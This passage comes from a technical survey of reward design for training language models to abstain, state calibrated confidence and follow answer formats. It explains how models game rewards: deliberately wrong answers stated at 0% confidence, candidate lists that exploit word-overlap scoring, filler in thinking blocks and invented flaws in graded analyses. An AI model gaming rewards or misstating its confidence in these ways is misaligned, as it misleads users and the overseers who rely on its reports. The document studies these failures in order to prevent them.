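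In these experiments, a model that abstains on a question may answer it when asked again. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each puzzle to the model trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About four in five of the added answers were right, so the model could solve many of the puzzles it had abstained on when it tried again.

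### Why behaviour departs from the formula

The break-even formula describes the best policy for a fully trained model with accurate estimates of its chances of answering correctly. Training has to find that policy from sampled responses and can fail to do so.

An abstention reward can reinforce abstention only if the model sometimes abstains already. Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of the open-ended maths problems that Jha and colleagues gave it. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight rollouts contains an abstention. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model never abstained.

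The researchers tried to solve this by first fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know" on questions it had got wrong. After the same reinforcement learning, with the same abstention reward of −0.25, it abstained on 81% of problems, while the model without this fine-tuning never abstained. The formula gives both models a break-even of 0.375, but they started reinforcement learning from different points.

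A gentler version, which taught the model to abstain on a random 30% of questions, ended at 35% correct, 26% wrong and 39% abstentions with a reward of −0.5. Jha and colleagues present this as halving the errors for a loss of ten points of accuracy, compared with the untrained model. Reinforcement learning without the extra fine-tuning had reached 66% correct and 34% wrong. Compared with that result, the gentler version lowered the share of correct answers by 31 points and the share of wrong ones by 8.

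The opposite failure is to stop answering. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model abstained on everything when trained with a penalty of 20, at which answering breaks even at an accuracy of 0.95. The same model could have learned a much better policy. When trained with a penalty of 10, it was right more than 99% of the time when it answered, and it would have earned 0.559 per puzzle under a penalty of 20, compared with 0 for always abstaining.

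The run with a penalty of 10 nearly ended the same way. Around step 80 the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles, but by step 300 the rate was back to about 10%. Mohamadi and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the model was learning when to answer. The recovery also depended on the few rollouts that still contained answers, because when every rollout in a group abstains, each one has zero advantage.

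Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call this the abstention trap and trace it to the mix of responses in each group. They trained models on factual questions with the ternary reward. Early in training, groups that contained both abstentions and other responses most often had only abstentions and wrong answers. Each of these groups pushes the model to abstain before it has had much chance to get better at answering. With batches of 64 questions, abstention rose to 100% and learning stopped. With larger batches, the models avoided this collapse but still lost accuracy early on.

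Wei and colleagues' results show that collapse isn't inevitable with this reward. Pan, Zhao and colleagues also trained a ternary baseline with batches of 64 in *TIAR* (2026) and didn't report a collapse, but they stopped after 20 steps.

Lowering the abstention reward slightly would not change the advantages in the groups that Gao and colleagues blame, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward there, just as it cancelled the format weight among four wrong answers. The size of the abstention reward can affect the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. This may explain why the reward worked so well on Jha and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. Eight blind guesses among four options include at least one correct answer 90% of the time, whereas eight guesses at an obscure name may include none.

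### One model for many thresholds

The same cancellation helps to explain why it was hard to train one model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. The training used the reward Kalai and colleagues proposed, which subtracts p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer when the target is p. An earlier attempt used GRPO with a different target for each prompt, but the hallucination rate hardly changed with the target. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on five different penalties and did only a little better. Its abstention rate varied by 8 points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models.

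*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that works much better. The researchers found that most groups contain only one or two distinct rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation removes nearly all information about the target. They therefore only subtract the mean. In a group of three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is then 0.75 at a target of 0.5 and 6.75 at a target of 0.9.

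This makes prompts with high targets dominate training, so He et al. multiply all the rewards for a prompt by (1 − p)ᵇ, which leaves the break-even at p. At b = 0, the reward is unchanged. At b = 1, a correct answer earns 1 − p and a wrong one −p, so no penalty exceeds 1. They raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training to get a strong signal early and stable updates later.

Holding b at 0 separated the targets early but made the abstention rate swing sharply. Holding it at 1 left the curves for different targets almost overlapping. This matters for training on the 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' scoring, which equals the b = 1 reward plus a constant that cancels when the group mean is subtracted. A scoring rule can set the right threshold for a test and still be a weak training signal. However, final test scores were broadly similar for all values of b, so the advantage of the schedule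 shows mainly in the training curves.

He et al. trained models on 30,000 maths and factual questions with targets between 0 and 0.9. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Learning to abstain reduced the model's ability only slightly. When the target was 0, so that it had to answer, its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% for a model trained on correctness alone.

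An accuracy of 81% falls short of a 90% target, and the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the subject. He and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the shortfall was 0.1 points when they pooled all the questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, it was 36.8 points, so a user who asks for 90% reliability on that kind of question won't get it. A model trained on correctness alone did only slightly worse on that test, with a shortfall of 37.2 points.

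Dropping the division may not fully explain the improvement. Mohamadi and colleagues had already left it out in their puzzle experiments. If they also left it out on MATH, the weak response of the one model they tested there must have another cause, such as the large penalties that He and colleagues scale down.

### Letting the group set the price

Gao and colleagues address the abstention trap with a reward that depends on whether any rollout in the group is correct. If at least one is correct, correct answers earn +1, while abstentions and wrong answers earn −1. If none are correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first half of training, they also use a plain correctness reward on half of the data so that the model keeps trying to answer.

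These are their results on NaturalQuestions, as correct / abstained / wrong in per cent:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Correctness only | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |
| Fixed ternary | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

KARL recovers many of the correct answers that the fixed reward loses, and it scores higher on the reliability measure that Gao and colleagues use. But it also gives more wrong answers. For Qwen, KARL's rate of correct answers is 14.4 points higher than the fixed reward's, and its rate of wrong answers is 19.1 points higher. If each wrong answer cancels out one correct answer, the fixed reward is better for Qwen and KARL is better for Llama.

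Part of the difference comes from how unlikely a correct answer must be before abstaining has the higher expected reward. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the other seven rollouts all contain answers. Under KARL, an abstention earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, so abstaining has the higher expected reward only when (1 − p)⁷ > p, which requires p below about 20%. Under the fixed ternary reward, the threshold is 50%. Whenever one of the rollouts succeeds, KARL also gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, which the ternary reward was meant to prevent.

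The correctness-only share of the first-stage data has to stay below 100%. When Gao and colleagues set it to 100%, the model stopped abstaining, and it never started again in the second stage because it produced no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues saw the same failure in open-ended maths.

Pan and colleagues vary the value of abstaining continuously, setting it at 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the rollouts that attempted one. They reason that abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p̂ and gives up an expected gain of p̂. An abstention is therefore worth +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

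Under the ternary reward, attempting an answer earns 2p̂ − 1 on average and abstaining earns 0, so abstaining already earns 1 − 2p̂ more than attempting. The new rule counts this difference twice, which doubles it but leaves the break-even at p̂ = 0.5.

Pan and colleagues' rule orders outcomes sensibly. They normalise the ternary rewards as usual, then add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. The rewards lie between −1 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 1, and a correct answer starts at least 1 ahead of an abstention. The adjustment is less than 1 whenever the group contains a correct answer, so it can't close that gap. By the same argument, an abstention never drops below a wrong answer. The adjustment is largest when every attempt fails, which makes an abstention on a hopeless question worth as much as a correct answer to another one. This doesn't favour failure over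 success, because GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, and such a group has no correct answer to outrank.

The rule's weakness is that p̂ can rest on very few attempts. If seven rollouts abstain and one gives a wrong answer, p̂ is 0 and every abstention gets the full bonus, which raises its advantage from 0.38 to 1.38. Yet a model that could answer the question correctly 60% of the time would still fail a single attempt 40% of the time. The rule therefore strengthens the push to abstain in the same groups that Gao and colleagues hold responsible for the trap. It also fixes the threshold at 0.5, which a designer would have to change if errors were especially harmful.

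The measured effect was small. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 questions and tested on the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, using a score that combines the precision and recall of a model's abstentions. Their method beat the fixed ternary reward on 17 of the 31 datasets, about as many as expected by chance, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% for the ternary reward. An adjustment at 0.3 of full strength did worse than no adjustment, while one at full strength did slightly better. Each result comes from one training run, so this pattern may be due to chance.

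### Requiring an explanation

A bare "I don't know" doesn't help a user who left something out of the question, so *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives extra reward for an abstention that correctly identifies what is missing. In one example, the user asks for x² + y and gives an equation that determines x but doesn't define y. The model should abstain and point out that y is undefined.

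Their reward gives 1 for valid format and adds a score for the content. Assuming that any boxed reply counts as valid format, the totals are:

| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | – |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", correct explanation | 0 | 2 |
| "I don't know", no correct explanation | 0 | 1.3 |

A small language model compares the explanation with a reference, so this component isn't a fixed check like the others.

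Like Logic-RL, Liang and colleagues' reward gives a wrong answer more than "I don't know" on questions that have an answer. They intended this to stop the model from abstaining on problems it should solve. As with Zhou and colleagues' recipe, the model learns to recognize questions that have no answer, but not to abstain when it can't solve one that does.

A model that can't name the missing information must also be more certain that no answer exists before abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering. Suppose the model would be right half the time if the question has an answer. The probability that no answer exists must then be above 60% if the model can always name the missing information, and above 83% if it never can.

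Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on questions of which about 30% were unanswerable. On their test set, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share on which it also gave a correct explanation rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. The model wrongly abstained on 20.4% of answerable questions, up from 18.8% before training.

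The penalty for needless abstention mattered a great deal:

| Content score for "I don't know" on answerable questions | Accuracy | Needless abstentions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

When abstaining scored 0, it was penalized no more than a wrong answer, and the model abstained on more than a third of the questions it should have answered. The first half-point change in that score produced most of the benefit.

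Liang and colleagues say the model preserved its performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the untrained model. But the same training without unanswerable questions reached 67.5% accuracy, ten points higher than with them, though that model abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable questions. Learning to abstain therefore lowered accuracy, and the loss was larger than most of those that Shi and colleagues measured.

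The bonus for explaining contributed less than the initial fine-tuning on worked examples. The model gave a correct explanation for 55.1% of unanswerable questions with both, 50.2% without the bonus, and 8.5% without the fine-tuning.

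## Rewarding stated confidence without rewarding hedged answers

When a model abstains, the user gets none of its partial knowledge. The model could instead give an answer along with the probability that it is right, and let the user decide whether 60% is good enough. To train this, a designer needs a reward that is highest when the stated probability matches the model's own estimate and that gives no extra credit for being vague or naming several candidates.

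### Honest uncertainty and hedging

A model's stated confidence is honest, or calibrated, when it matches how often the model is right over many questions. If the model states 70% confidence in each of a hundred answers, about seventy should be right. "1494, with 60% confidence" gives one answer and one number, and a program can score both. A hedged answer such as "Probably 1492 or 1494, though I'm not certain" doesn't commit the model to either year.

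Paying for doubt in itself would encourage hedging. Suppose a component adds 0.1 to any response that expresses uncertainty. The model can add "I may be wrong" to every answer and collect the 0.1 whether it knows the answer or not, and the phrase stops telling the user anything. A useful confidence reward has to depend on both the stated probability and the outcome. (A long answer makes many claims, and each would need its own score.)

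### The Brier score

A proper scoring rule is a rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score. Let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The penalty is

(q − y)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

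The second term on the right depends only on how likely the answer is to be right. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model states its actual probability of being right. At p = 0.3, a model that states 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21. Stating 0% raises it to 0.30, and stating 90% raises it to 0.57.

The square is needed because the plain distance |q − y| would reward a model for stating extreme confidence instead of its true chance of being right, p. The expected penalty would be p + (1 − 2p)q, which is lowest at q = 0 when p is below one half and at q = 1 when p is above it. A model with a 30% chance of being right would do best to state 0%.

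### The safe weight

The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The usual solution is to add it to a correctness score:

R = y − λ(q − y)²

Here λ is the weight on the confidence penalty. A model that does its best and states q = p earns on average

p − λp(1 − p)

A model that deliberately answers wrongly with q = 0 earns exactly 0. Sabotage therefore pays when p − λp(1 − p) is below 0, which means

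λ > 1/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is never less than 1, so sabotage never pays when λ ≤ 1. Above 1, it pays on every question where p is below 1 − 1/λ:

| λ | Sabotage pays when p is below |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | Never |
| 1.25 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 |

With λ = 2 and p = 0.3, an honest answer earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, so the model would do better to write nonsense and state 0% confidence, which earns 0. With λ = 1, the same honest answer earns 0.09.

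An outcome table reveals the same problem:

| Response | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 90% confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Correct, 10% confidence | 0.19 | −0.62 |
| Wrong, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 10% confidence | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wrong, 90% confidence | −0.81 | −1.62 |

At λ = 2, a correct answer with 10% confidence ranks below a wrong answer with the same confidence, which is an inversion. The limit on λ is essentially the dominance condition. The correctness scores differ by 1 and the confidence penalty varies by at most λ, so every correct answer ranks above every wrong one when λ is below 1. At λ = 1, the only tie is between correct and wrong answers with 0% confidence.

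Even a safe weight changes how much the model gains from trying. At λ = 1, the expected reward for honest answering is p². Raising the chance of success on a hard question from 0 to 0.1 then adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 under correctness alone. At λ = 0.5 it adds 0.055, but the penalty for misstating confidence is half as large. If the designer also gives a reward of a for "I don't know", then at λ = 1 abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering whenever p is below √a.

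### Training with a Brier reward

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models on this reward with λ = 1 and called the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong and a confidence between 0 and 1.

By their theorem, the expected reward for any given answer is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. Among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. The proof extends to other proper scoring rules if, at any stated confidence, the penalty for a right answer does not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the correctness reward.

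The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, fails that test. It penalises a right answer by −ln q, which is 4.6 at 1% confidence and grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no fixed reward for correctness can always offset it.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which the model has to combine facts from several passages. They had removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. These are the results on HotpotQA and, averaged, on six datasets that the model hadn't trained on:

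| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of answers, grouped by stated confidence. RLCR reduced it from 0.37 to 0.03 but lowered accuracy by about one point.

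The comparison with correctness-only training slightly overstates RLCR's advantage, because the correctness-only model was never trained to state a confidence. The researchers got one by adding a request for a number to the end of its response. The separate classifier is a stronger baseline, and RLCR beat it by a small margin without needing a second large model.

On maths, RLCR's advantage was smaller. Its calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for correctness alone and 0.10 for the classifier, and accuracy was again almost unchanged. But the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.78 to RLCR's 0.67 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A model could reach a low calibration error just by stating its average accuracy every time, which would not help a user decide which answers to trust.

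The reward reduced calibration error more than the written analysis did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without any analysis reached 0.09. On unfamiliar datasets, however, RLCR's error was 0.21, which is still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several mutually exclusive answers to one question from these datasets, RLCR's confidences often added up to more than 100%.

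They subtracted the group mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation. Normalising each component separately, as GDPO does, would undermine this reward. Suppose one of four rollouts is correct and all four state 25% confidence. Under the plain sum with λ = 1, the correct rollout receives 0.44 and the others −0.06. With separate normalisation, the correctness component gives the correct rollout +1.73, but the Brier component gives it −1.73, because a right answer at 25% has a worse Brier score than a wrong one. With equal weights, all four advantages are zero. This happens whenever the rollouts share a confidence below one half, so a model that accurately reports low confidence on hard questions would get no training signal from answering one correctly.

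### When the weight is too large

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, generalised the theory and tested what happens beyond the limit. They let a right answer with confidence c earn f(c) and a wrong one g(c), where f and g can be any smooth functions. The model can't gain by sabotage if

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0

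for every c between 0 and 1, and if f is at least as large as g as c approaches 0. The first condition makes honest confidence optimal. The second requires a right answer with no confidence to earn at least as much as a wrong one with no confidence. For the Brier reward, these two values are 1 − λ and 0, which gives λ ≤ 1 again.

Their analysis also connects stated confidence to the confidence targets of Kalai and colleagues. Imagine asking the same question at every target t between 0 and 1, with the usual penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that states confidence c answers at every target below c and abstains at the rest. If the designer averages the results with a weight of 2(1 − t), which gives low targets more influence, a right answer earns

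∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

and a wrong one earns

−∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

This is the Brier reward with λ = 1, so it trains for all the thresholds at once. Each user can then apply their own threshold to the model's stated confidence.

Tan and colleagues then trained small models with both safe and unsafe rewards. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA questions with two source passages removed at random. The last column is the same measure of separation as before:

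| Reward | Accuracy | Accuracy on hard questions | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 42.0% | 21.0% | 0.551 | 0.53 |
| Correctness and Brier, λ = 1 | 41.7% | 20.3% | 0.064 | 0.75 |
| Correctness and Brier, λ = 2 | 28.6% | 9.6% | 0.041 | 0.89 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score, weight 1 | 9.5% | 2.0% | 0.024 | 0.97 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005 | – |

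At λ = 1, accuracy was about the same as when the reward counted only correctness. At λ = 2, the model lost more than half its accuracy on hard questions but only about a sixth on easy ones, as the formula predicts. The logarithmic score lowered accuracy more because, at that weight, deliberately answering wrong earns more reward than trying on any question the model has less than a 65% chance of getting right.

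Both measures of confidence improve as accuracy falls sharply, because it is easy to be certain about a deliberately wrong answer. Choosing a reward by calibration error alone would therefore select one of the worst models in the table.

The logarithmic score is safe to use if its weight is reduced to about 0.19 and the stated confidence is kept above about 0.5%. The penalty is then bounded, and accuracy in the experiment stayed at 41.9%.

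Crossing the limit did harm in some runs but not others. With λ = 2, the same model's accuracy fell to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems. Its accuracy barely changed on BigMath, another maths set, even on hard problems that it solved only about a third of the time. Qwen3-4B's accuracy didn't collapse on DeepMath either, although formatting failures make those runs hard to compare. As with abstention, training can reinforce wrong or empty answers given with low stated confidence only if the model already produces some, which may explain part of the difference.

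Some of the models that gave up wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Many designers would welcome this abstention on a question the model can't answer. But with λ = 2, the designer has unintentionally set a break-even of 0.5, and a fabricated answer with 0% confidence gets the same reward as "Unknown".

A small version of this effect appeared even at λ = 1. On hard HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-4B abstained 25% of the time after training with the Brier reward and 6% after training on correctness alone. It answered 18.9% correctly with the Brier reward and 21.3% with correctness alone. The untrained model had abstained on 27%, so the Brier reward mostly preserved abstention that correctness-only training removed. This fits the p² formula, under which an answer that is unlikely to be correct earns almost nothing.

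Designers can also choose whether a reward favours overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues built safe rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. On the HotpotQA questions in the table, the 3-billion-parameter model's average confidence was 23 points above its accuracy under the safe reward most lenient towards overconfidence, compared with 6 points under the Brier reward.

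### "Sure" and "unsure"

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, have the model give an answer and say "sure" or "unsure" instead of stating a number, and they count "unsure" as an abstention. For each question, the training program samples ten responses, and a small language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. A response earns 1 if it says "sure" and its answer is in a group of at least five, or if it says "unsure" and its group has fewer than five. Otherwise it earns 0.

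This confidence component rewards consistency, whether or not the answer is correct. A model that gave the same wrong date ten times and said "sure" each time would receive the full reward for it. An and Xu therefore added an accuracy component worth 1 for a correct answer. They also count both components only when the response has the right tags in the right order.

The accuracy component solves only part of the problem. Suppose all weights are 1 and the format is valid. A correct answer that three of the ten responses share earns 3 with "unsure", and a lone wrong answer earns 2 with "unsure". A wrong answer that all ten responses share earns 2 with "sure" but only 1 with "unsure". The reward therefore still trains the model to express confidence in a consistent misconception, and the accuracy component can correct that misconception only if some responses contain the right answer.

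An and Xu trained on one set of factual questions and tested on three others. Their main measure combines how well a model keeps the correct answers it already had with how well it abstains on questions it used to get wrong. On the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 70.8 with their method, compared with 65.0 for the best alternative. On the dataset used for training, it scored 74.3, while a supervised method scored 79.0. Agreement among responses seems to be a useful sign of knowledge on new questions, but it is weaker evidence than checking against the right answer.

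### DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to grade proofs, because a proof has no final answer for a program to match. The model scores a complete and rigorous proof 1, a sound proof with minor errors 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof 0. This grader is learned, unlike the fixed checks in a rule-based reward, but the same questions arise about how its scores are combined.

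The model that writes the proofs must also analyse its own proof and grade it. The researchers had noticed that, without this training, it tended to claim its proofs were correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The reward is

R = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

The format score is 0 or 1 and acts as a gate. The self-assessment score is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the grade the model gives itself and s is the verifier's grade, multiplied by a score for the quality of the written analysis. With valid format and a perfect analysis score, the totals are:

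| Verifier's grade | Model claims 1 | Model claims 0.5 | Model claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A fatally flawed proof scores 0.24 if the model reports the flaw and 0 if it labels the proof correct. A correct proof that the model labels correct scores 1.0.

A model can't increase its reward by writing a bad proof on purpose, even though it gets 0.24 for admitting the failure. A correct proof that the model wrongly grades 0 still gets 0.76, over three times as much. Suppose a proof has probability p of being correct and is otherwise fatally flawed. A model that can't judge its proof and always grades it 0 gets 0.24 + 0.52p on average, which is more than 0.24 if p is above 0.

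The self-assessment is scored by the absolute difference between the grade the model claims and the grade its proof receives, which isn't a proper scoring rule for probabilities. If the proof can receive only 0 or 1, and p is the probability that it receives 1, the model does best to claim 1 when p is above one half and 0 when it is below, so it learns to give a verdict on its proof but not to state how sure it is.

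The quality score for the analysis closes another loophole. While training the verifier, the researchers realised that it could earn the full reward by predicting the right grade and inventing flaws to justify it. They trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and multiplied the reward by that model's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades remained just as accurate.

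Since a learned verifier supplies the grades, a flawed proof can earn the full 1.0 if the verifier misses the flaw and the model confidently calls the proof correct. Shao and colleagues reduced this risk by retraining the verifier on new proofs that were hard to check. Human experts judged that the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but this result reflects the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the weights of 0.76 and 0.24 contributed.

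### Naming several candidates

A model can also hedge inside the answer by listing more than one candidate. Whether this pays depends on how the verifier compares text. Many question-answering rewards use the F1 score, which measures word overlap:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose two one-word answers are equally likely. If the model names one, it earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. If it names both, it always shares one word with the reference and earns 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. These are the averages under three common rules:

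| Scoring rule | Name one | Name both |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.5 | 0 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Reference found anywhere in the answer | 0.5 | 1 |

Under F1, adding a second one-word candidate raises the expected score whenever that candidate is more than half as likely to be correct as the first. A model that is 60% sure of one answer and 40% sure of another therefore has a higher expected score if it lists both. With ten equally likely candidates, naming one scores 0.1 on average and naming all ten scores 0.18.

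Honest wording also scores lower on F1 than a bare list. If the reference is 1494, "1492 1494" scores 0.67 and "1492 or 1494" scores 0.5, because "or" counts as a word. "Probably 1492 or 1494, though I'm not certain" has eight words and scores only 0.22. Training on F1 would therefore favour a list with no sign of doubt.

This kind of gaming has occurred in training search agents, which look up information before answering. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that a reward based on exact match often led the model to write very long answers to raise the chance of including the right one. A strict exact match would score such answers zero, so the check presumably accepted any answer that contained the reference. *ZeroSearch* switched to F1, which lowers the score of long answers but still gives partial credit to a short list of candidate answers.

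Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, compared three answer rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model. The first was word recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and the model responded by adding a lot of irrelevant information. The second subtracted a penalty for length:

0.2 × log₂(answer length / (8 × reference length))

The penalty ranges from 0 to 0.8. The model's answers became much shorter, but it then listed candidates in the space it had. The formula permits this because an answer can be eight times as long as the reference before it is penalized, which allows eight one-word candidates when the reference is one word.

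Wu and colleagues' third reward came from a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged whether the answer agreed with the reference. It beat the other two by 34.7 and 19.5 points, and they report that it effectively dealt with the gaming. However, the same judge supplied both the reward and the test score, so part of the gain comes from training on the measure used for testing.

Some designers guard against hedged answers in advance. *GRASP* (2026), which trains a search agent with an F1 reward, caps the answer score at 0.25 if a response contains more than ten answer tags, counting both opening and closing tags. The cap deters a model from submitting many separate answers, but it doesn't affect a list inside one pair of tags, where F1 rewards listing.

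Answers can get longer without being hedged. In *SanSi* (2026), a model's short answers grew from an average of 2.6 to 3.6 words during training, and 17.5% of them contained the reference answer plus extra words, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for "Dr. Socrates". A grader judged 95.6% of the answers with extra words correct and 1.2% hedged. With another version of the reward, answers doubled in length and F1 fell from 39.5 to 29.1, but the share the grader judged correct stayed at about 37%. A designer who sees answers getting longer can check whether the model is listing candidates by reading a sample.

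The simplest protection against hedged answers is to accept one answer per response, compare it with a list of accepted forms and have the model state its confidence in a separate field. If users would benefit from seeing several candidates, the model can give each a probability. When the λ = 1 reward is applied to every candidate, a candidate with an accurately stated probability p adds p² on average, so a 50% candidate adds 0.25 and a 1% candidate adds only 0.0001. The verifier must merge duplicates before scoring, or the model could collect the reward twice by writing the same answer in two ways.

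## Rewarding format without inviting format gaming

A format score is meant to get the model to put its final answer where the verifier can find it, and to keep its reasoning visible and separate from that answer. A program can test the answer's placement directly by trying to extract it, but it can test for visible reasoning only indirectly. A pattern can confirm that there is text between the thinking tags but not that the text is reasoning, and much format gaming takes advantage of this.

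### Why models learn format first

A model can earn the format score on every prompt, including the ones it can't solve. Suppose it uses the required tags in 44% of its responses and solves a particular problem 5% of the time. In 99% of groups of eight rollouts, some rollouts use the tags and some don't, so the format score favours some over others. Only about a third of those groups contain a correct answer.

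In the small open experiment whose author chose weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, the model learned format quickly. With a format-only reward, the share of responses with valid answer tags rose from 0.438 to 0.967 in the first 20 steps. With an accuracy-only reward, the accuracy score rose from 0.377 to 0.498 over 100 steps.

### The exploits in Logic-RL

While training their puzzle-solving model, Xie and colleagues kept finding responses that earned reward in ways they hadn't intended. They list seven kinds but don't publish the early rules that allowed them, so the middle column here is an inference.

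| What the model did | Rule it probably satisfied | Purpose it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the thinking block and answered directly | The answer is in its tags | Visible reasoning |
| Put its reasoning inside the answer tags | The answer tags contain the right answer | An answer the verifier can isolate |
| Guessed repeatedly without reasoning | One guess matches the reference | A single answer reached by reasoning |
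| Added irrelevant nonsense to the answer | The answer is present | A readable response |
| Gave the right answer in a form the program couldn't extract | The tags are in place | Reliable extraction |
| Went back to thinking after giving an answer | Every required tag appears | An answer based on finished reasoning |
| Repeated the question or wrote "thinking process here" | The thinking block isn't empty | Visible reasoning |

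The fifth looks more like a mistake than an exploit, because the model loses the reward for the answer and keeps at most the format score. The placeholder in the last row may have come from the published prompt, which contains the words "reasoning process here" between thinking tags.

Xie and colleagues then required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. That rule catches a missing thinking block, a return to thinking after the answer, and guesses spread across several pairs of answer tags. It doesn't catch a list of guesses inside one pair, or filler between the thinking tags. They also required the thinking to contain genuine reasoning, but they don't explain how a program checked this. A program can reject known phrases or very short blocks, but longer filler can still pass.

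They call the final reward "nearly unhackable". The best evidence for this is the model's accuracy. After training, it solved 80% of the puzzles with seven people, which it could not have done by guessing because each has 128 possible answers. Filler earns little beyond the format score on these puzzles.

The choice of model and prompt also affected how hard the format was to learn. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept writing blocks of Python code that broke the rules, and penalties didn't fully stop this, so Xie and colleagues chose another model. They also recommend putting the opening thinking tag at the end of the prompt, which makes the format much easier for a base model (one without post-training). The format check then has to count that tag as present, or it will reject every response.

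### Penalising particular exploits

Guessing is more likely to earn a reward on multiple-choice questions. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, used four-option medical exam questions and penalised two exploits. In one, the thinking block just states the answer, for example that ketotifen eye drops are the best treatment. In the other, the model reasons before the opening thinking tag.

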